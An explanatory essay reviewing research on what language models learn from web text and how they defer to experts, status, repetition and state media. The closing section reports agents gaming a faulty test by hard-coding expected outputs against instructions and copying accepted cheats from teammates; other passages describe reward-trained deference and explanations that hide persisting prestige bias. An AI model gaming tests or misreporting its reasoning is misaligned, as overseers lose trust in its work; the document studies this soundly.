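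A model seems to pick up traits together when its pretraining text links them, as it links a love of Wagner and other details of one man's life to his name. The traits separate when the fine-tuning data ties one of them to a context, as the poisonous recipes tied harmful behaviour to fish. Subliminal learning adds links that exist only inside a particular network. A developer can find the first two kinds of connection by reading the demonstrations, but not the third, so to learn what a model has copied they have to test behaviours that the demonstrations never showed.

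## What models trained on the public web have in fact absorbed

Researchers usually can't see a language model's training data, because most developers don't publish it. Nearly every model in public use has also gone through fine-tuning and reward training. If such a model repeats a myth or favours a government, the cause could be the web text, the developers' selection from it, or the later training. Researchers therefore have to infer the cause from what the model writes, with some help from open data sets and small training experiments.

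### Common misconceptions

The best-known evidence in 2021 was *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because they hold a false belief. Lin, Hilton and Evans distinguish two reasons a model might give a false answer. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 (it is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication well enough. But when it wrote that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, the reason may have been that it had learned its training text very well. They call this second kind of error an imitative falsehood, a false answer that has a high probability in the training data. Better imitation should remove the first kind of error and produce more of the second.

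The results for GPT-3 seemed to confirm this:

| Weights | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

However, the test counts any answer without a false statement as true, even "No comment". Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered "You smash a mirror." The last column barely changes after the first row, so the larger models mostly replaced empty answers with false ones. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid the question, but no model did significantly better than random guessing on that version.

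Lin and colleagues had removed many questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which lowered that model's score. But larger models also did worse in GPT-Neo/J, a separate family that had not been used to select questions. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions is unlikely to have caused the errors.

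GPT-3 answered at a temperature of zero, so a misconception shared by most writers would completely hide the minority's correct answer. The prompt also mattered. The largest model gave true answers 58 per cent of the time after a prompt that encouraged truthfulness and 12.5 per cent of the time after one that encouraged falsehood. A person with internet access scored 94 per cent.

The decline with size didn't last. Lin and colleagues' published paper already includes newer models whose largest versions did better than the medium-sized ones. For one of these, from Anthropic, the larger versions still did worse without later training that built a prompt about honesty into the model's weights. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the benchmark's developers, reports that scores now seem to rise with size even among base models. Base models still score well below chat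 models with similar general abilities, so later training evidently also helps.

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared the public scores of 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, small models became less truthful as they got better at a test of common-sense reasoning, while larger models improved at both. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion weights. Families trained on carefully selected text, such as Phi and Qwen3, showed no decline at any size. But Qwen3 differs from its predecessor in more than its data, and Amin acknowledges that the comparison can't isolate the effect of selection.

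One plausible explanation is that the web contains both the myth and its correction, and a larger model is better at predicting which of them follows a particular question. Another is that the test questions have been online since 2021, so newer training data may include them. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) also cast doubt on the scores by showing that simple rules could pick the right option 79.6 per cent of the time in the original multiple-choice version without seeing the question. The developers responded with a two-option version. Models scored about as well on it as before, so they had probably not been exploiting this flaw.

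Comparisons with people on other myths give mixed results. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that models believe fewer myths about psychology than people do. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested 28 statements about autism and found the reverse, with models wrong 44.8 per cent of the time and people 36.2 per cent. Almost a fifth of these people had a close relationship with someone autistic, which may have helped them. How often a model repeats a misconception seems to depend on the topic, and perhaps on how widely the correction has spread.

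### Text that a government wrote

Governments coordinate news through scripts, which researchers can sometimes identify. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts. They added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set of web pages.

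They measured the overlap in sequences of five words. If $u$ and $v$ list how often each sequence occurs in two documents, the similarity of the documents is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Two documents that each contain 100 different sequences and share 20 of them score 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Two research assistants read samples of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 per cent of these pairs involved copying, and the other 95 per cent.

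About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text. This is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3 and 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The government's wording had spread to many other pages, which often gave a reader or a model in training no sign of its source.

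Unlike CulturaX, the training data of commercial models is not open, so Waight and colleagues tested whether those models had memorised the wording of the state text. They selected 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from that text, gave each model the first ten words, and counted how often it nearly reproduced the rest. The models did so for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This suggests that their training data included the state text, but doesn't show how much of it.

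#### Adding state media to a model's training

To test for a causal effect, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion weights and very little Chinese in its original data. They used three sets of up to 64,000 documents:

- news articles that followed government scripts
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date
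- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX

All versions then received the same fine-tuning in English. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a model that had received only the fine-tuning. When a model had trained on just 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects in the same direction.

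Some of the changes were large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on extra web pages answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democracy. The one trained on unscripted news also answered no, but described the political system as a hybrid. Training on the scripted articles also affected answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing shares many tokens with simplified Chinese.

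The experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, but it probably exaggerates the effect of the same amount of text in ordinary pretraining. The model trained on these documents last, and recent examples tend to influence the weights more than earlier ones. The 80 per cent figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was.

#### The same question in two languages

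If Chinese text mainly affects answers in Chinese, commercial models should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had given to the same question in the two languages, with both answers shown in one language to hide which had been translated. For questions about China, they chose the answer originally in Chinese as the more favourable one 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

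When a model judged the answers, the gap was bigger for larger models. The judge rated the answer in Chinese more favourable 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers in its language tended to be compared with those in English. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the research, reports that Claude 3 Sonnet's answer was more favourable in the local language 75 per cent of the time for countries with the least press freedom and 54 per cent for those with the most. The team has since found the same patterns in newer models,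 which also complete the state-media phrases much more often.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of state media from other differences between languages. Chinese writers with no connection to the state may also describe China more favourably than English writers do, and developers may fine-tune their models more thoroughly in English. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence best explains all of them together. They also found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o for 99 per cent of the prompts, in English as well as Chinese. Both companies could draw on much the same web, so differences in how they selected data or later trained their models probably explain much of that gap.

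#### Volume and availability against reputation

The makeup of the training data could explain these results, even if models give official newspapers no special weight. State media are usually free to read and many other sites reprint them, whereas independent newspapers increasingly charge readers, and some are suing to stop AI companies from using their articles without payment. Censorship also removes text that would contradict the official version. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it produces a lot of text on a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data. Consistent phrasing should help because a model can learn repeated wording as the most likely answer, even when a larger number of texts say something else in varied ways.

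In the training experiment, the scripted and unscripted articles both came from state-controlled media, so a difference in the outlets' standing is unlikely to explain why the scripted ones had a stronger effect. But the researchers never varied an outlet's reputation while keeping its text the same, so they can't rule out that reputation adds something. Official newspapers also have high status within China, so status and volume go together in this case. If models learn more from sources that other documents agree with, as they did in the controlled experiments with invented newspapers, widespread reprinting would strengthen the effect further.

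### What models have learned about the reputations of news sources

A model can also learn from the web what people think of a newspaper. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites by set criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the sites it rated unreliable. The models did less well on the sites it rated reliable, and GPT-4o mini classified a third of these as unreliable.

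A second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, has a middle category. The models agreed with it on over 90 per cent of the sites at either end of its scale but differed widely on those in the middle. GPT-4o mini called 75 per cent of the middle sites unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash called only about half of them unreliable. All three models were more likely to call a reliable site unreliable if it leaned right politically.

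This test doesn't isolate reputation, because the models could judge the homepage itself. When they had to justify their ratings, they often mentioned neutral language for reliable sites and sensationalism for unreliable ones. A model could produce such ratings from style alone, without having learned anything about the site. Agreement with the rating services also partly reflects prominence, since Media Bias/Fact Check considers a site's traffic and age.

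Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested how a news outlet's name alone affects vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They made images of news pages by combining six articles on uncontroversial topics with the mastheads of eight British, American and international outlets, so that only the masthead changed for a given article. They asked the models whether each page came from a credible news source and measured the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to that of "No".

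For Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion weights, the log-odds of "Yes" ranged from +6.32 for *The New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*. These correspond to probabilities of 99.8 per cent and 1 per cent if "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers. The order of the eight outlets closely matched the professional ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (where 1 is a perfect match), though with so few outlets the true figure could be far lower. A picture of the logo without the name produced a similar order. The rest of the page gave no information about the outlet, so the model must have learned these reputations in training.

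The model's ranking also contained mistakes. It gave the *Daily Mail* a score of +1.48, equivalent to an 81 per cent probability of "Yes", although Media Bias/Fact Check rates the paper's credibility as low. It also placed the *Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, which the rating service ranks higher. Fame might explain these mistakes, but eight outlets are too few to show whether famous newspapers generally score too well.

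Larger models in the InternVL family separated the outlets more widely. But size was not the only factor, because two models from different developers, each with 7 billion weights, had ranges of 2.3 and 10.9. Liao and Cao attribute that difference to pretraining data, but the models' later training may also differ. Liao and Cao also cite a 2025 study by Yang and Menczer, in which text-only models rated news sources from their names alone. The ratings agreed only moderately with experts', and the models were more willing to rate popular sources.

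Such results show that models can report a source's reputation, but not that they learned more from reputable sources during pretraining. A model could read thousands of comments calling a newspaper trustworthy and still learn equally well from a tabloid's articles. Slocum and colleagues found something similar in fine-tuning experiments, where a model recognised a warning that documents were unreliable but still adopted the more plausible claims in them.

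### How much of the range of opinion survives later training

Pretraining text contains many opinions on most subjects, and a base model that imitates it well should be able to reproduce their spread. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this spread remains after later training. They compared three base models with their developers' post-trained versions, using 59 economics questions from a Pew Research Center survey of Americans.

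The first task, which they call emulation, was to answer as individual people. Each model gave many free-text interview answers, and another model sorted these into the survey's four options. The second task, estimation, was to state directly what share of people would choose each option. The researchers measured the error as half the sum of the differences between the model's shares $q$ and the real ones $p$:

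$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \lvert p(y)-q(y)\rvert$$

If people split 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent between the options and a model always chooses the first, the error is 0.6. The table gives the average over all respondents and six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
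| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were clearly better at emulation, while the post-trained models were slightly better at estimation in two of the three pairs. The post-trained models' interview answers were very similar to one another, even at a high temperature of 1.5. So they seem to retain information about how opinions vary, and can report it when prompted, but no longer reproduce that variety when they answer as individuals. The chess network Maia-2 similarly retained knowledge at low skill settings without using it.

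The base models' advantage may come partly from giving varied answers, since giving every option an equal share would produce about the same error (0.271). But on a second measure, which penalises near misses less, the base models beat equal shares in 20 of 21 comparisons. The pairs of groups that disagreed most in the survey also tended to disagree most in the base models' answers, although the models shrank the differences to about 70 per cent of their real size. Post-trained models roughly doubled the differences, which made the groups look more like stereotypes.

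A much larger comparison, described in The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, supports the same conclusion. Researchers used Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Base models from three families predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the persona selection model could explain the loss of variety. A base model can write as many different people, but a post-trained model may write as the Assistant playing a Democrat or a Protestant, which would make its respondents resemble one another. Later training might instead just make outputs less varied, without any change of character, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The two kinds of model also received different prompts, because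 a base model needs an interview to continue while a post-trained one can follow an instruction. Nobody outside the leading companies can repeat the comparison on the most capable models, because the companies don't release the base versions.

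## Prompt experiments on whether finished models defer to experts and high status

Prompt experiments show a finished model a claim, state who made it, and measure how much the model's answer changes. They give only indirect evidence about what the model learned in training. A model that follows a professor's hint must have learned something about professors, but it may have learned this from novels in which people listen to professors, or from reward training. It may not have learned any more from professors' own writing than from anyone else's.

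Deferring to an expert is often right. If a model is unsure about a diagnosis and a doctor suggests one, the model should give that diagnosis a higher probability. The more informative experiments therefore compare how far the model shifts towards the expert with how far the expert's reliability would justify shifting.

### Advice from students and physicians

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each question had nine versions: one without advice, four with a line endorsing the right answer, and four with a line endorsing a wrong one. Within each group of four, only the adviser changed. The table shows how advice changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on a set of medical questions. The model got 54.3 per cent right without advice.

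| Adviser | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

Wrong advice did more harm when it came from a more senior adviser, both in this model and in most of the others. The physician's wrong advice made this model wrong more often and also more confident, as its probabilities became more concentrated.

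Oddly, correct advice from a first-year student made the model less accurate (top of the first column). It also lowered the accuracy of two Gemma models, by 8 and 9 points. These models may avoid an answer because a beginner suggested it.

Some of the other results are harder to interpret. Qwen-2.5-14B answered 29.5 per cent of the algebra questions correctly without advice, and did better with any advice, even wrong advice. Its score rose by 18.5 points when a high-school pupil endorsed a wrong answer and by 11.4 when a professor did. The extra line probably helped the model handle the format of the question. If so, its score without advice understates what it can do. The professor's wrong advice still did more harm than the pupil's, but it is unclear how much harm either did.

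Mammen and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason are no safer than others. But they measured the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the models write out their reasoning first, so the experiment doesn't test whether reasoning would have helped.

They also looked for the cause inside the models. They collected correct answers written in the style of an expert and in the style of a novice, with no mention of who wrote them, and computed the average difference in network activity between the two. When they subtracted this difference while a model was reading a physician's wrong advice, the model's accuracy moved back towards normal. Sounding like an expert and being called one therefore seem to produce partly the same internal activity. The paper doesn't report the effect of subtracting a random direction instead, a check that Jiao and colleagues made in their chess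 experiments.

### A professor, a friend and a dog

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026), the models did write out their reasoning. The researchers took 800 multiple-choice questions for each of three small models, with 2 to 4 billion weights, and picked one option per question as the target, whether or not it was correct. They then added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)", or the same sentence with "my friend" or "my dog" instead of the professor. To estimate probabilities, they ran each question 200 to 500 times without a hint and the same number of times with each hint.

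They measured the effect in log-odds. If the model picks the target with probability $p$ without the hint and $p'$ with it, the shift is

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This measure avoids a problem with counting changed answers. A shift of 2 raises an answer's probability from 50 to 88 per cent, but from 90 to only 98.5 per cent. The hint is equally strong in both cases, and the second gain is smaller only because the answer has less room to rise.

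| Source of the hint | Mean shift, Qwen 3.5 | Mean shift, Gemma 4 | What Qwen's shift does to an answer at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 3.86 | 3.42 | rises to 92% |
| Dog | 2.40 | 2.08 | rises to 73% |
| "A malicious actor trying to mislead you" | 0.44 | 0.44 | rises to 28% |

The friend's hint had almost the same effect as the dog's. Expertise therefore influences these models, but the dog's hint had over 60 per cent of the effect of the professor's. In one run, Qwen's written reasoning included the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition." If the experiment had compared only a professor's hint with no hint, the whole effect would have seemed due to the professor.

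The shifts followed a simple pattern. On average, they were about the same whatever the target's initial probability, at least between 10 and 90 per cent, and the other options roughly kept their proportions to one another. Guo and colleagues describe the shift for source $s$, question $q$ and target $i$ as a sum of two parts:

$$\Delta \approx \alpha_s+\eta(q,i)$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is the strength of the source, and $\eta(q,i)$ is how easily a hint moves the model towards answer $i$ to question $q$. The dog and the friend mostly had large effects on the same questions, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. When the team predicted a model's answers with one source's hint from its answers with the other two, including $\eta$ cut the error to between a quarter and just over a third of what it was without it.

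### Hints from a source that is always wrong

A source's stated accuracy gives an exact standard for how far a hint should move an answer. In another experiment, the prompt described a predictor that is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If the target is correct, the predictor names it with probability $r$. If some other option is correct, the predictor names the target with probability $(1-r)/3$. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the target should therefore shift by

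$$\log\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}=\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

On a question with four options, a predictor that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than chance, so its hint should have no effect. If the predictor is right less often than that, its hint is evidence against the suggested answer.

| Stated accuracy | Shift by Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5% | −1.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
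| 25% | 0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

Both models moved towards an answer that the prompt ruled out. Qwen's shift at 95 per cent is correct only because its shift is always large. The stated accuracy had little effect on Gemma's answers.

The models could also move away from an answer when a source rejected it. When the professor thought the answer was *not* C, the mean shifts were −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. The models seem to respond far more to what the sentence recommends than to how much its source should be trusted. When the team placed the hint in a mock web page and told the models not to rely on it, the shift fell by 1 to 2 but remained clearly positive.

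These models are very small by current standards, and a larger model might be better at the calculation that the sentence about accuracy requires. The results also concern multiple-choice questions, where the hint names one of a few listed options.

### How reward training could make a model follow hints

Suppose that reward training gives a reward $R$ whenever the model picks the hinted answer $i$, and that a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from, as is common in practice. If $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for each answer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, training looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

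$$R\,\pi(i)-\beta\sum_j \pi(j)\log\frac{\pi(j)}{\pi_0(j)}$$

The best solution multiplies the probability of the hinted answer by $e^{R/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. This raises the log-odds of the hinted answer by exactly $R/\beta$, regardless of their starting value or who gave the hint. The other answers keep the same proportions relative to one another. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.6$, the log-odds rise by 1.67.

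That looks like the pattern in the language models, but it compares the model before and after reward training on the same hinted prompt. The experiments compare a hinted prompt with an unhinted one, both after training. Guo and colleagues connect the two by splitting the measured shift into three parts:

$$\Delta=A+B-C$$

$A$ is how much the hint already moved the model before reward training, $B$ is what the training added on hinted prompts, and $C$ is how much the training changed the answer when there was no hint.

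They then trained a small network on 800 artificial questions with hints from two sources, one useless and the other right about 47.5 per cent of the time on four options. Reward training gave the same reward for following either source. Afterwards the useless source had a substantial effect and the informative one a larger effect, much like the dog and the professor. The useless source's influence came from the reward, while the gap between the sources came from what the network had learned earlier.

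This shows that reward training could produce the pattern, and it plausibly does, since people who rate answers sometimes prefer agreement to truth. But the team had no versions of the three language models from before reward training, so they could not measure $A$, $B$ and $C$ at that stage. Pretraining alone may have taught the models to follow hints, because in ordinary text the next answer is often one that someone has just suggested.

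### Institutions, popularity and repetition

*Whose Facts Win?* sets two sources against each other on facts that no model can know, whereas a hint competes only with what the model already knows. The researchers gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, place or product that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They asked for that detail first without sources and then with an invented source above each table. They measured how much an answer's probability changed when the sources were added, which removes the effect of any existing preference for one of the two details. They also showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever table comes first or last.

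Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Government agencies came first overall. Every model also preferred a named source to none.

The models also distinguished between sources of the same kind, preferring newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Of all the prompt experiment results, this one is closest to prestige bias, because circulation and follower counts measure how many people pay attention to a source. But people may read a newspaper because it is accurate, so the models could be using popularity as a sign of competence. Academic titles, which indicate competence more directly, had only a weak effect. These questions were about invented people and products, on which a title confers no particular expertise, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the strong effect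 of a professor's hint.

Repetition overturned the ranking. The team set one government table against social media users who agreed with each other, and varied how the agreement appeared:

- When two users each had their own copy of the same table, the models switched to the users' version, and the average preference moved by 33.9 percentage points.
- When a single table carried both users' names, the preference moved by only 6.2 points, and the models stayed with the government.
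- When one user's table appeared twice, the preference moved by 30.0 points, almost as much as with two separate users.

The models were therefore responding to repeated text far more than to the number of people behind it. Telling the models to consider who supports each option and to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model to answer the same way with and without repetition, combined with a prompt about credibility, removed up to 79 per cent of the effect.

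Repetition in these experiments acts within a single prompt, whereas repetition in training changes the model's weights. Both effects could favour a source that many websites reprint.

The preferences are also less stable than the ranking suggests. When the researchers asked the models which of two sources was more credible, the answers went significantly against the models' behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. A model's stated view of a source is therefore an imperfect guide to whether it will follow that source.

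### Prestige in paper recommendations

When asked for the best paper on a subject, a chatbot may give an answer that depends on who wrote the papers and how often they are cited, as well as on their content. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested eight models on 250 questions about computer science. Each prompt listed ten real papers with their abstracts, authors, affiliations, citation counts and venues (the conference or journal that published them). It also gave each author's h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite their work. The team then swapped these details between prestigious and obscure papers without changing any title or abstract.

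The recommendation changed in 39.2 per cent of cases. Part of this may be chance, because the team ran each combination only once, at settings that let a model give different answers to the same prompt. The average choices are better evidence, since random variation should not move them in a particular direction. The most prestigious papers made up 30 per cent of each list. They received 52.1 per cent of the recommendations with their real details and 32.5 per cent after the swap, close to their share of the list. The least prestigious papers rose from 11.8 to 20.2 per cent, also about their share. Prestige evidently accounted for much of the leading papers' advantage. But the swap did not transfer that advantage to the least prestigious papers, so the abstracts probably still had some influence.

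Inflating the credentials of one middling paper had much less effect. When the researchers gave such a paper elite authors, a top venue and three to five times as many citations, the models recommended it 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 25.6 per cent.

In a pilot, three small models chose among ten cards that had the same title and abstract and differed only in signals of prestige. Venue mattered most, followed by the authors' h-indices and then citations, while affiliation had almost no effect. Together, the five signals explained only a small part of the choices. Venue is a mixed cue, because acceptance at a leading conference brings status but also means that reviewers judged the paper good.

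The team tried telling the models to ignore prestige. A strong instruction reduced the share of changed recommendations from 44.2 to 31.4 per cent, but it reduced the share of explanations that mentioned prestige much more, from 31.6 to 7.6 per cent. A user who read only the explanations would think the instruction had worked better than it had. A milder instruction slightly increased the share of changed recommendations in the three commercial models combined.

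### How far a good record carries

The model had seen no track record for any of these sources. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models such a record. In an invented village, two men forecast each week which of two things the river will do. A 20-week log shows that one was right 18 times and the other 10 times, no better than chance. One of them then endorses an explanation of some village event, such as a recurring fever. The explanation is either natural (conditions in the goat pens) or spiritual (spirits of the burial ground). The table shows how much more probable, on a scale from 0 to 100, the models judged a claim to be when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did.

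| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six models used the record for new forecasts. Five also extended it to natural causes, although skill at predicting a river is weak evidence of knowledge about goats. Llama applied it almost only to river forecasts.

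The numbers in the last column may be small only because the models already dismissed the spiritual claims, rating them between 0 and 7 before anyone endorsed them. Guan therefore asked the models to answer as lifelong residents of a village where people think spirits exist, which raised these ratings to between 26 and 63. The gap between natural and spiritual causes remained for Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, and to a lesser extent for DeepSeek, but disappeared for Qwen. DeepSeek was also unusual in another test, where it rated real-world religious claims, such as those about God and the afterlife, 31.5 points more probable when the better forecaster supported them than when the worse one did.

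Every model gave the better forecaster less extra weight on natural causes when he credited his success to a river spirit than when he said he had read a marked post in the water. Sonnet, answering as a village resident, also gave him more weight on spiritual causes when he credited the spirit (20.8 points) than when he credited the post (2.0 points).

These models used evidence about reliability much better than the two small ones that followed a predictor with a stated accuracy of zero, but they are also much larger and saw a full log instead of one sentence. The measures differ too, because Guan's table compares two endorsements with each other and so leaves out any effect an endorsement has regardless of who gives it. A model could pass this test and still give some weight to someone whose forecasts are no better than chance.

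#### Scientists and spiritual leaders

In another of Guan's studies, the sources were identified only by their role, with no track record. Hoogeveen and colleagues had asked 10,195 people in 24 countries to rate vague, impressive-sounding statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. In the human data that Guan uses, people rated the scientist's credibility 4.34 out of 7 and the guru's 3.69 for the same statements. Guan had the six models rate these statements too, once as themselves and once in the role of particular participants. In ten of these twelve tests the models rated the guru higher, and in the other two they rated the sources about equally.

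Guan then wrote two equally meaningless statements in the vocabulary of physics. The leader's rating fell in all twelve tests, and ten of them now favoured the scientist. People in the original study rated even New-Age statements higher when they came from a scientist, but the models mostly gave higher ratings when the speaker suited the style of the statement. Next-token prediction would teach this pattern, since spiritual leaders write most New-Age text. However, two statements of each type are too few to show how general the reversal is.

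A third study, based on work by Davoodi and Lombrozo, tested how confidence in a belief changes when a trusted expert calls the mechanism behind it a mystery. On a seven-point scale, people's confidence fell by 0.61 points for their religious beliefs and 1.13 for their scientific ones. When models played the same people, their confidence in science fell at least as much in most cases, but their confidence in religion hardly changed. As in the survey answers that Grief-Albert and colleagues collected, the contrast was sharper in the finished models than in the people they were imitating.

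### Rank without a difference in skill

To separate status from competence, Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave different ranks to two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy rated how positive a film review was, saw the other's rank and rating, and could then revise its own rating. Barkett counted how often each moved its rating towards its partner's, over about 500 trials per condition. In other conditions the partner was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model.

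| Partner | Rank of GPT-4.1 nano | Rank of partner | GPT-4.1 nano moved | Partner moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Senior | Junior | 24% | 59% |
| Same model | Equal | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Senior | Junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Junior | Senior | 77% | 74% |

Between identical models, the label alone produced a gap of 35 points. Barkett also concludes that differences in capability matter more than status, because GPT-3.5 Turbo moved 78 per cent of the time even when the ranks were equal. But the stronger model moved almost as often in that condition, so the weaker one was not deferring to it in particular. A more likely explanation is that different models start with different ratings more often than identical models do, and under Barkett's definition a model can count as deferring only if its initial rating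 differs from its partner's.

The table also fits a simpler description, in which labelling GPT-4.1 nano "senior" made it keep its own rating whoever its partner was, and GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its rating about three-quarters of the time under every label.

The two copies had equal skill, but their labels mixed status with expertise. The senior model was a "senior expert and team leader" and the junior one a trainee, so the prompt presented one as better at the task. Barkett adapted an experiment on people that used military rank in a visual judgement task, where rank implied nothing about skill, and deliberately made the ranks relevant to the task. Giving one copy a grander title with no bearing on film reviews would be a cleaner test of deference to status.

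### Copying from equals

Models can also copy a source that has no special standing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents (models that use tools to carry out a task) programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer, and the instructions forbade cheating. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

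Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The teammates had no titles, record of success or higher rank.

The stated author of a cheat made little difference to whether agents copied it. Showing a lone agent a working cheat with no named author raised cheating from 4 to 12 agents out of 60, and attributing the cheat to a teammate whose work had been accepted did not raise cheating further. In a later experiment, all 84 agents copied a cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when the record attributed it to their own earlier attempt. The actual author mattered far more. Agents copied cheats written by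 other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

The word "accepted" mattered too. When the record also reported that an audit had overturned this verdict, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, although they had seen no cheat. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission, and compares this to people breaking rules more often after seeing others get away with it. The record also contains a working method, which would explain why most agents copied even a cheat labelled rejected. In the first experiment, the agents copied the idea rather than the text, since every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

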